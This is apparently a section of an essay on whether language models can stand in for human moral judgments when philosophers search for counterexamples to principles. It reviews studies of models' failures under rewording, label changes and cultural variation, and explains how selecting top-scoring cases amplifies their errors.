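In Wu and Dreher's study, the character ratings from Llama-3.1-8B correlated with people's at .92 across the four versions of the story. Yet the model rated Dr Bauer almost identically for staying silent (4.09) and for going to a newspaper (4.08), while people rated him 1.23 points higher on average for reporting the fraud than for staying silent. As Wu and Dreher acknowledge, a correlation over four means is a weak statistic, and here it hid the model's failure to reproduce a difference that the survey was designed to measure.

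### When people disagree

A stand-in can also pick the majority's answer every time and still misjudge the majority's size. This is easy to see in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. Each scene offers two outcomes that differ in who would die. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) ran 52 models through thousands of randomly generated scenes each and compared the models' choices with the original human data.

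A feature's value is how much it shifts the choice, averaged over all the other features of the scene. For humans against pets, people's value was about 0.6, meaning they spared the humans about 80% of the time and the pets about 20%, a difference of about 60 points. GPT-4's value was above 0.9, so it spared the humans more than 95% of the time. It exaggerated the preference for larger groups by a similar amount. Between pedestrians and passengers, people were almost evenly split, with a value of 0.1 in favour of pedestrians, or about 55% to 45%. GPT-4's value was 0.5, or 75% to 25%.

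A model that exaggerates a majority can inflate the conflict score. The principle that a car must protect its passengers gives protecting them a verdict of 1. On these averages, the human verdict is 0.45 and GPT-4's is 0.25, so the conflict score is 0.55 with people and 0.75 with the model. GPT-4 matches the human majority, but it makes a nearly even split among people look like a strong objection to the principle.

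Other models differed from people less predictably. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (by 0.7), and the next version favoured pedestrians by the same amount. Larger open-source models were generally closer to people, but updating a model did not reliably bring it closer. A philosopher who reruns a search after an update may therefore get different counterexamples even though people's views haven't changed.

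Models show the same weakness on everyday disputes, which are less artificial than crash scenes. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from 1,618 posts on the Reddit forum that also supplied the long ETHICS scenarios. They recorded how opinion split on each post rather than a single label, using 51,776 human verdicts in total. Models may have been trained on the forum, and their verdicts often favor whoever is telling the story, so the team had a model rewrite each post in neutral terms. The team then discarded any rewrite that still resembled a forum post, which left 7.2% of the original collection. In a check, people who read the rewrites understood the main facts the same way as people who read the originals.

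The team asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts and measured the gap

$$\Delta = \left| \text{share of people who accept the act} - \text{share of model answers that accept it} \right|$$

The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25 from people's answers, and Claude models had 0.28. A "council" that pooled several models' answers did best, at 0.22. Models matched people well on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.3 for the council. A gap of 0.34 from an even split means giving one answer 84% of the time, so always predicting 50% would have done much better on those dilemmas.

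Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up only 35.2% of theirs. Prompting models with sets of values sampled from those people mention on the same topic improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%. Better prompting can therefore recover a good deal of the human disagreement that models otherwise miss, but this method needs a large collection of human explanations.

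A trolley problem with three options shows how models can converge on one answer when people disagree. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites a study of bilingual students in which 26.9% would push a man to his death to stop the trolley, 34% would flip a switch, and 39.2% would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch, though doing nothing was the students' most common choice.

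### Which people?

A human verdict is always the verdict of a stated group, and models predict some groups better than others. Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari examined this in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which Dolan describes in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026). They had survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries about six kinds of moral concern, including care, loyalty and purity. They asked several OpenAI models how the average person in each country would answer the same questions.

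The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. Using local languages did not remove the pattern in a follow-up with 4,666 people in nine countries. The same project also tested Llama and Gemini models. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality, produced a similar result.

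The questionnaires measured general values, not verdicts on particular cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model would mispredict a Moroccan's verdict on Transplant. But the results suggest that asking the model to answer as a Moroccan would be a poor substitute for asking Moroccans.

Personas also seem to help little within one country. In Wu and Dreher's study, changing a persona's age by almost 16 years shifted the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points on the six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. Two human samples differed by 0.34 points in how far they thought Dr Bauer acted from duty, but no model given matching personas and wording reproduced a difference of more than 0.07. Those samples differed in recruitment as well as age, so we can't tell which effect the models failed to reproduce. Russo and colleagues also tried personas, with ages and genders drawn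 from the forum's users, but these did no better than the OpenAI models without personas.

### Models from 2026

Most of these results come from models that are at least one generation old. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, repeated the motive questions from the whistleblower survey with four recent models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated him as more concerned for others than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points depending on the model and the version of the story, and as less eager to harm his colleague, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. The five older models erred in the same directions, often by more, but they answered all the questions in one request, while the newer models answered them one at a time, so it is hard to say how much the newer models have improved.

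Motives matter to a counterexample search because they can change the verdict. For example, someone who exposes fraud purely out of spite is an obvious test of the principle that exposing fraud is always admirable, but a judge who rarely suspects spite may miss it. In a similar story about an insurance company, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's written explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on the version, compared with at most 1% of answers from Google's Gemma 4 12B. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. Case writers can therefore reduce this error by stating motives outright.

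Wu and Shi also examined Gemma's internal activity, using simple detectors trained on texts that state a person's motive. Gemma rated hostility low, and the detectors also found only a weak signal for it. Its ratings for duty were higher than the internal signal, which suggests that some of the extra virtue it attributes to people arises when it produces its answer. A model's stated ratings may therefore not be the best predictions a researcher could extract from it.

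*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared the share of 640 personas who chose each answer with the share in the real population. It used general survey questions about matters such as housing and the environment, not moral verdicts. The results were discouraging. GPT-6-sol's shares were off by 31 percentage points on average, against 30 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. The best of the six models, DeepSeek-V4.1, was off by 23. Being far more capable at most tasks has not automatically made newer models better at reproducing how a population divides.

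Good results from new models on old surveys also call for caution. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found that 66 used a fixed set of cases. The newer the model, the more likely it is that those cases, and people's answers to them, were in its training data. Having seen them would not help a model predict people's verdicts on new cases written by a search.

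### Training on people's choices

Models can also be trained on human responses instead of relying on a prompt. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this for psychology experiments in general in *Centaur*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset that *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) puts at about 10 million responses from 160 experiments. The topics include decision-making, memory, learning from examples, and repeated choices between uncertain rewards. The training method, QLoRA, stores the original model in compressed form and adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which makes it feasible to retrain a model this large.

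Binz and colleagues kept a separate test set for their model, Centaur. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, accepts that Centaur appears to predict the decisions of some participants in that set, and that it does remarkably well on their "cognitive decathlon" benchmark. Binz and colleagues present a model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in every domain as a crucial step towards a unified theory of cognition. The dispute is over whether matching people's behaviour is a sign that the model works as human minds do.

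That dispute matters little for a counterexample search, which needs only the prediction, except that a model that gets the right answers by a different route is more likely to go wrong on unfamiliar cases. Centaur also provides no direct evidence about moral verdicts, which are not among the main categories in its training data. A moral version would need a comparable number of individual answers to moral questions, and the 464 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues assembled are a very small start.

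### Does validation use up the savings?

In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, a reply to Dillion and colleagues, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) discuss how to interpret a model's surprising verdict on a new vignette. People might give the same verdict, the model might have reacted to an irrelevant detail in the prompt, or the vignette might be too unlike its training data. Harding and colleagues argue that researchers can only find out by asking people, which is the work the model was meant to save.

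This objection applies especially to a counterexample search, because the search reports only surprising verdicts on new vignettes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would condemn 5% of the acts that a principle permits, and that a good stand-in condemns 90% of the acts people condemn and 5% of those they accept. Out of 1,000 permitted acts, the model will correctly condemn 45 of the 50 that people condemn, and wrongly condemn about 48 of the other 950. When it condemns an act, the chance that people agree rises from 5% to about 49%. That makes the act well worth showing to people, but the model's verdict alone is not enough to publish it as a counterexample.

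Harding and colleagues do not object to using models as weak evidence that shifts a researcher's expectations, but they argue that many things can do that without counting as experimental data.

A defender can answer that validating a stand-in doesn't require human verdicts on every case. In the earlier example, having fifty people judge each of 10,000 cases took more than 4,000 hours of reading. A random sample of 200 of those cases would take about 83 hours. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the human mean on 190 of the 200, it is probably that close on between 91% and 97% of all 10,000. Human verdicts on a small sample can therefore justify a reasonable degree of trust in the stand-in on thousands of similar cases.

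Harding and colleagues consider a version of this reply, in which a future model has proved so accurate for some populations and topics that researchers stop asking people. They object that moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s, while a model's training data describes a fixed period. This justifies repeating the validation periodically, but it is a weak reason to reject the validation for a search that takes a week.

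Deciding which cases count as similar is harder. The sample supports trusting the model only on cases written in the same way as the sampled ones, and a generator that learns from its scores will start writing different ones. Even a small change in wording can sometimes make the model unreliable on a case. And if the model is close on 95% of the 10,000 cases, it is further off on about 500. The sample gives an estimate of how many such cases there are but doesn't identify them, and the search will rank higher any whose errors exaggerate the conflict with the principle.

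## What happens when the case is new or its wording changes?

Counterexamples often depend on a few words. Transplant tests the principle only if the surgeon's secret is certain to be kept, and a single clause can stipulate that. A generator that refines its cases will make many such small edits. The stand-in has to respond to edits that change the moral question and give the same verdict after edits that don't. Researchers have found language models failing in both ways, though the worst results come from older or smaller models.

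### Same words, different meaning

The best evidence on whether models miss changes in meaning comes from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, a follow-up to the study in which Dillion and colleagues found the .95 correlation. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues took 30 scenarios from that study and reworded each one to change its meaning while keeping most of the words. In one pair, Person X cuts off a local elder's beard either "to shame him" or "to shave him", a difference of one letter.

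They recruited 400 Americans online, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original items or the reworded ones, again on a scale from −4 to 4. Four models rated both sets, answering each query ten times. The models got the same instructions as the people, plus some example scenarios with ratings. One model was Centaur, Binz and colleagues' retrained version of Llama 3.1.

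| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

A model could match these four models' correlations on the original items just by telling good acts from bad ones. People rated 14 of those acts at −1.96 or below and the other 16 at 2.40 or above. A judge that gave every bad act one score and every good act another would correlate with people's averages at .99.

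Rewording moved people's ratings of many acts into the empty middle of the scale, but the models' ratings mostly didn't make the same shift. People's average rating crossed zero on eight of the 30 items, although sometimes only just, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. A simple benchmark is to ignore the new wording and use people's ratings of the original items, which correlate at .54 with their ratings of the reworded ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini did no better than that, and Llama and Centaur did somewhat better.

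Schröder and colleagues also tested whether the same straight line could predict ratings of the reworded items from ratings of the originals for both people and a model. For both Llama and Centaur, separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better, so the rewording affected the model's ratings differently from people's. Centaur behaved much like the Llama model it was built from, so its extra training on human responses made little visible difference here.

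Their explanation is that language models learn from sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), so good performance should carry over to text that looks like the training data but may not if that text means something else. They also cite a mathematical proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can use observations of people to find a model that responds as people do to every possible input. If the proof applies to language models, any given stand-in must fail on some inputs. The proof doesn't establish how common those inputs are or whether a generator would come across them, which a philosopher running a search would want to know.

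### The elderly mosquito

In the original version of one of the 30 items, Person X closes the elevator door before an elderly neighbour can get in, and people rated this −2.36 on average. In the reworded version, the neighbour is an elderly mosquito. People's average rose to 1.22, presumably because keeping a mosquito out of an elevator is harmless or even a small favour to the passengers. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely moved, from −3.47 to −3.28, so a search that relied on it would wrongly treat the mosquito case as one people condemn.

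Suppose a philosopher is testing the principle that an act that harms no person is not wrong. The principle permits shutting out the mosquito. On this scale zero is neutral, so "not wrong" means a rating of zero or more, and a natural conflict score is how far below zero the judge's rating falls, as a share of the maximum:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\ -\text{rating})}{4}$$

The mosquito case scores 0.82 out of 1 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the search reports a strong counterexample. The counterexample is false, because people agree with the principle and the case scores 0 with them as the judge.

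Several other reworded items also describe acts that apparently harm no person, so the same search can be run on six of them.

| Act | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating | Score with GPT-4o-mini | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Lashing a pony with a blade of grass for breaking loose | −1.10 | −3.56 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
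| Shaking a crying baby doll until it is damaged | −1.62 | −3.46 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Removing a pizza from a dead body in a morgue | −0.44 | −2.52 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Setting traps to kill rats in the neighbourhood | 1.24 | −1.59 | 0.40 | 0 |

The model ranks the shave first, but people on average find it acceptable. People object most to the doll, which the model ranks third (and someone might reply that breaking a doll harms its owner). Three of the six cases are false counterexamples, and the model exaggerates the conflict in the other three. A philosopher who read only the first few cases would still find the pony useful, since people do seem to object mildly to lashing an animal even when it can't feel much. But she would have to ask people to learn that the pony is a better case than the shave.

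All six items started as acts that people condemn, and the rewording removed the victim or most of the harm. A generator searching for acts that this principle permits and the judge condemns might well produce cases the same way, by keeping the language of cruelty and removing the victim.

Rewording the good acts produces errors in the other direction. People rated working on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and the same campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81. Because the model rates the second campaign so highly, a search that relied on it would wrongly accept the campaign as a counterexample to "never help the guilty escape punishment". The search would also wrongly reject it as a counterexample to "it is always good to help prisoners go free", although people disapprove of the campaign.

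### Were the items too strange?

One objection is that elderly mosquitoes are such an unusual subject that a reader may assume a mistake and judge the sentence the author probably meant to write. People and models were both told that surprising words were not errors, but the instruction may have had little effect on a model's answers. People also found the reworded items harder, and their ratings varied more. The standard deviation averaged 1.58 points on the original items and 2.23 on the reworded ones, so people disagreed a good deal about the mosquito, which they rated 1.22 on average.

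Still, some of the worst errors were on sentences with nothing odd about them. In one original item, Person X takes a shortcut during a marathon in order to win. In the reworded version, Person X runs on the course during the marathon in order to win, which involves no cheating. People rated this 1.22 and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.9. GPT-4o-mini also gave 3.74 to someone who finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate its key, while people gave −0.47. It gave 3.81 to someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children, while people gave −0.32.

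GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.9 points for the original items and 2.8 points for the reworded ones. Because the errors grew, the lower correlation is not only a result of people's average ratings falling in a narrower range for the reworded items, from −1.87 to 3.01. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the errors stay the same size.

Strangeness is also a poor excuse for a model's errors when it has to judge philosophers' cases, which are strange on purpose. A model might still handle a page of careful stipulations about a hospital much better than a sentence in which "mosquito" looks like a typing error. The 30 items can't settle that, because they are all single sentences. They do show that a model can appear excellent on familiar sentences and then fail on sentences that differ from them by a word or two.

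### Verdicts that move when the morals don't

A stand-in can also change its verdict when nothing morally relevant has changed. Takemoto asked four models to choose between two outcomes in the Moral Machine's crash scenes by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with one of those models, LLaMA2-7B-chat, and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's apparent preferences, such as whether to spare the young or the old, almost entirely reversed.

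With the new labels, the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. When Oh and Demberg swapped the original labels, so that the scenario listed first was called "Case 2", it strongly favoured "Case 1" whatever the case contained. A bias toward one label can look like a moral preference if the scenes aren't balanced. If the outcome that spares the elderly is labelled "Case 1" in 60% of scenes, a model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the elderly 60% of the time. Oh and Demberg found such imbalances in the original data. After they balanced it, some models showed no significant preference on several dimensions. The same models were accurate on scenes that posed no dilemma, under every version of the prompt.

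A question's phrasing can have a similar effect. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models favour doing nothing over acting more strongly than people do, a tendency called omission bias. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their verdict could depend on which option "yes" stood for. The researchers traced both biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

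Those two biases would distort a search for counterexamples to "maximise lives saved". That principle often requires someone to step in, as the surgeon must, and the natural question is whether the surgeon should operate. A judge that prefers inaction and tends to answer "no" will often reject what the principle requires. The philosopher would then collect many apparent counterexamples to consequentialism, some of which came from the form of the question. Asking instead whether it would be wrong to operate would make the bias towards "no" favour the surgeon, but the omission bias would remain.

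### Retelling an ordinary quarrel

The largest test of this kind used everyday conflicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum behind Scruples. A model rewrote each post in 11 ways meant to leave the conflict intact. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them did. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged all the versions, choosing from essentially the same five verdicts as in Scruples. This produced 129,156 verdicts.

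Surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Short additions meant to sway the reader, such as a remark that everyone the narrator had talked to took their side, flipped 10.8%. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% as mostly noise, because the models didn't always agree with themselves when they judged the same text three times. Depending on the model, the three answers weren't identical for 4% to 13% of posts. These figures overstate the flips to expect from noise alone, because three answers have more chances to disagree than one new answer has to differ from the usual one. The expected rate is roughly one third to two thirds of those figures. For GPT-4.1 that would be at most about 2.6%, whereas surface edits flipped 7.3% of its verdicts, so trivial edits do seem to have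 a small effect.

The effect of point of view is too large for noise to explain, but its name is slightly misleading because most of the effect appeared even when the narrator was still telling the story. Retelling the post in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts. Keeping the first person but dropping the forum's special vocabulary and ending with "Am I at fault?" flipped 21.3%. The models may have learned how that forum usually votes and may reproduce those patterns when a text sounds like one of its posts.

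GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, yet the changes in point of view flipped 17.2% of its verdicts. A researcher who tested it only by repeating the same question would find it consistent but learn little about how it would judge the same case written differently.

Flips were much more common on some cases than on others. A model flipped 8.9% of the time when its usual verdict was that only the other party was at fault, and about half the time when its usual verdict was that everyone was at fault. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", which was supposed to help his case, and three of the four blamed him.

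That example shows why not every flip is a mistake. A man who insists that he did nothing wrong may be a little more self-righteous than one who asks whether he did, and people might blame him more too. The study has no human verdicts on the rewritten posts, so we don't know how often people would also have changed their verdicts. If they would have done so in the same cases, the model would still be predicting them correctly. Schröder and colleagues' experiment is smaller but gives stronger evidence on this point because people rated both versions.

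Changing the instructions had a larger effect than most changes to the story. On 100 posts in their original wording, asking a model to explain itself before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts compared with asking for the verdict first. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put instructions that apply to the whole conversation, changed 22.5%. With no instructions at all, the models gave friendly advice, and another model inferred a verdict from it. This changed 55% of verdicts. Over the full sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The 55% figure is probably too high, because two people who sorted a sample of the advice into the five verdicts agreed only 66.1% of the time.

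A search would normally give the model the same instructions for every case, so the instructions wouldn't randomly favour one case over another. But two philosophers who tested the same principle with the same model could get noticeably different lists of counterexamples if only one of them asked for explanations before verdicts.

### A bad smell in the prompt

Long cases include incidental details, some of them unpleasant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such details sway a model. The idea came from experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls seemed to make people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower seemed to make them less so. The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or of a foul smell. They then placed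 these before unrelated moral questions.

Unpleasant texts generally made the models harsher about other people's conduct and less likely to choose the right action themselves. The largest effect was on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. In clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the probability it gave to the action that follows the moral rule fell by over 30% on average. Pleasant and neutral texts also lowered that probability, so the extra text itself, rather than its mood, probably caused at least part of the drop. A test on 500 everyday acts from the Norm Bank is more relevant to a model used as a judge. Unpleasant texts made Qwen3-4B over 20% more likely to answer "It's wrong" in that test.

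GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant effect on those 500 acts and almost none on 250 Reddit dilemmas. Unpleasant texts did make it somewhat less likely to pick the right action in the clear-cut scenarios, but those scenarios test what the model would do, whereas a counterexample search uses its judgments of other people. On this evidence, a philosopher who uses a large model has little reason to worry that descriptions of smells will affect its verdicts.

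### Have newer models fixed this?

None of the four models that Schröder and colleagues tested was among the strongest of 2025 or 2026, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, is small and cheap. A brief search found no repeat of their experiment with models from 2026. The closest match is ETHICS-Contrast, a set of 200 pairs that Thomas and colleagues built for *ProMoral-Bench* by making small edits to scenarios from ETHICS. Half of the edits reverse the correct label and half leave it unchanged, so the set tests both whether a model misses changes that matter and whether it reacts to changes that don't. In one pair, the narrator puts shampoo in a woman's coffee in the original and sugar in the edited version.

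With a plain prompt and no examples, the models did well on both the original and the edited scenarios. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98% on the originals to 94.5% on the edited versions, Claude Sonnet 4's from 96.5% to 91%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97% to 92.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 96% to 91.5%. These scores appear to cover all 200 edited scenarios, including the 100 whose label stayed the same. A model that ignored the edits would have got nearly all of the 100 label-reversing scenarios wrong. Even if all their errors fell on those scenarios, GPT-4.1 would have got 89 of them right and Claude 82.

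More elaborate prompts made the results worse. One had the model ask and answer questions about the case, write three summaries, choose the best and then decide. With this prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98% on the originals to 86% on the edits. Another had the model criticise and revise its own answer, and in an example from Thomas and colleagues, the model got the sugar wrong. They note that these were generic versions of each method and that better versions might improve the results.

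ETHICS-Contrast is good evidence that the larger models of 2025 usually notice when a small edit changes the meaning, but weaker evidence that they predict people's verdicts on the result. Three of the paper's authors decided the labels, and nobody surveyed the public. The three agreed on 193 of the 200 pairs. One of the other seven replaced a snail with a mosquito in "I crushed a snail with my foot", and they couldn't agree whether this made the act acceptable. The edits were also meant to be realistic and to have clear answers, and the models only had to choose between two labels. On the reworded items in Schröder and colleagues' study, people's average ratings were often close to zero, where a label is least informative and a number would be most useful for a search. Since both the models and the items differ between the two studies, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from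 better models and how much from easier items.

Progress on the opposite failure is less clear. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Changes to the instructions and the text still flipped 19.4% of the models' verdicts. The models often rechecked their conclusions as they reasoned, but mostly on the cases where verdicts were unstable anyway.

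Newer models may even be worse at imitating people in general. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large international study, involving scientists from Helmholtz Munich, which found that training models to be helpful assistants makes them worse at imitating human behaviour, and that this effect has grown with each generation. The study covers human behaviour broadly, so its results may not carry over to moral verdicts, but they fit Cheung and colleagues' finding that chatbot training is the likely source of the omission bias and the lean towards "no".

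Someone choosing a judge today could reasonably expect a large recent model to distinguish a mosquito from a neighbour, but it would be rash to expect the model to rate the mosquito at 1.22 or to give the same answer when someone else retells the story. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against human responses for every new application. That is manageable for a survey with fixed questions, but a generator that keeps rewriting its cases can create a new application between rounds, which would require another check.

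## What does picking cases by the model's score do to its errors?

A model's average accuracy measures how often it is right across a whole list of cases. A counterexample search keeps only the cases where the model's verdict contradicts the principle being tested, and errors are usually much more common among those cases than across the whole list. This can happen even if the model is equally reliable on every kind of case.

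### How many of the finds are real?

Suppose all verdicts are yes or no. The principle conflicts with people's verdict on a share p of the cases that the generator writes, and the stand-in matches people on a share a of cases, whatever the principle implies about them. The search flags a case when the stand-in's verdict differs from the principle's. That happens when people reject the principle's verdict and the stand-in predicts them correctly, or when people accept it and the stand-in gets them wrong. So

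$$\text{share of flagged cases that are real} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

If p is 2% and a is 95%, people reject the principle's verdict on 200 of 10,000 cases, and the stand-in flags 190 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 cases. So people reject the verdict on only 190 of the 680 flagged cases, or 28%.

Now suppose the philosopher repairs the principle so well that it conflicts with people's verdicts on only 20 cases in 10,000. The stand-in flags 19 of these and 499 others, so under 4% of the flagged cases are real conflicts.

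| Principle conflicts with people on | Real finds, 90% accuracy | Real finds, 95% accuracy | Real finds, 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 2% of cases | 16% | 28% | 67% |
| 0.2% of cases | 2% | 4% | 17% |

As a principle improves, a larger share of the apparent counterexamples are the stand-in's mistakes. Repairing the principle cuts the number of real conflicts found from 190 to 19, but the number of mistakes hardly changes (490 before the repair, 499 after). Even for a principle with no counterexamples, the search would return about 500 mistakes. For half of the apparent counterexamples to be real, the stand-in's error rate has to be as low as p, which after the repair means 99.8% accuracy.

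Using a second group of people as the judge wouldn't solve this. The Indian workers who relabelled the ETHICS scenarios matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. With p at 2%, 24% of the finds from a judge that accurate would be real.

The number of flagged cases is also a poor guide to how good the principle is. A total of 680 could come from a stand-in with 97% accuracy and a principle that fails on 4% of cases, or from a stand-in with 93.2% accuracy and a perfect principle. A check on 200 random cases that finds 190 matches can't rule out either accuracy.

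The value of p depends on the generator as well as the principle. A generator that writes difficult cases will probably lower the stand-in's accuracy but may still be worth using. If it raises p to 20% while accuracy falls to 80%, half of the finds are real.

### How far to discount a rating

A similar calculation works for ratings. Suppose the stand-in's rating is the human rating plus an error, M = H + e, where H and e are independent and normally distributed and the error averages zero. If μ is the average rating and r is the correlation between M and H, then

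$$E[H \mid M = m] = \mu + r^2 (m - \mu), \qquad r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same formula for reward models. An extreme rating usually has two causes, an extreme human verdict and an error in the same direction, and on average each contributes in proportion to its variance. The expected human rating is therefore closer to the average than the stand-in's rating is.

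On Dillion and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings was .95, so the shrinkage factor r² is about .90. On the reworded items, GPT-4o-mini's correlation was .53, so r² is about .28. If the average rating is 0 and the stand-in rates a permitted act −3 (seriously wrong), the expected human rating is −2.7 for GPT-3.5 but only −0.8 (slightly distasteful) for GPT-4o-mini.

This illustration is not fitted to those studies. Their scales stopped at −4 and 4, and GPT-4o-mini's errors on the reworded items depended heavily on the original wording, so they were not independent of the case. A stand-in that already gave cautious predictions would need less discounting or none.

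### The optimizer's curse

Discounting matters most when a search compares many cases and reports the one with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one that error has raised.

If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. This overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value. According to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, the average falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart. Across these three cases, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then to 98%.

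A search against a good principle is close to the worst case, because people find most of the acts it permits about equally acceptable. Suppose they would rate every such act at 1 on the scale from −4 to 4, so the principle has no counterexamples. The stand-in is unbiased, and its errors have a standard deviation of half a point. If the generator writes ten cases, its lowest rating will be about 0.2 on average. With 1,000 cases it will be about −0.6, and with 10,000 about −0.9, so a longer search makes an acceptable act look more objectionable.

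The same thing happens when analysts use one model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefits. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study refugee matching and note that such estimates tend to be too optimistic. Similarly, the model that selects a case in a counterexample search gives a poor estimate of how strong that case is.

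Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". If every case has the same shrinkage factor, the adjustment moves the scores toward the average without changing their ranking, so the top case is still the best choice. If some kinds of case are harder to predict, their scores shrink more, and the ranking can change. Suppose the average rating is 0. If the model rates a plainly written case −2.6 and the factor is .9, the expected human rating is about −2.3. If it rates a bizarre case −3.6 and the factor is .3, the expected human rating is about −1.1, so the philosopher should prefer the plain case.

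### Forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In a counterexample search, the measure is conflict between the principle and the model's verdicts, and the goal is conflict between the principle and people's verdicts.

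Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and it is behind the optimizer's curse. Suppose the principle is "maximise lives saved", and the generator writes fifty versions of a story in which a nurse breaks a promise to one patient to save three others. People mildly disapprove of all fifty. The stand-in's ratings vary with the wording, so the version with the most disapproving rating is one whose wording made the rating especially harsh. The philosopher gets a real but weak counterexample that looks strong.

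In extremal Goodhart, selecting cases by a measure leads to cases unlike those used to check it. An obvious way to raise the stakes in a case about saving lives is to increase the number of lives. RoBERTa's pleasantness function from ETHICS did fairly well on ordinary pairs of scenarios, but it scored the death of everyone on Earth as less bad than the narrator having a severe car accident. Suppose the narrator can save everyone on Earth by crashing her car. A search using that function would rank letting everyone die above crashing and report a dramatic counterexample, although most people would presumably want her to crash.

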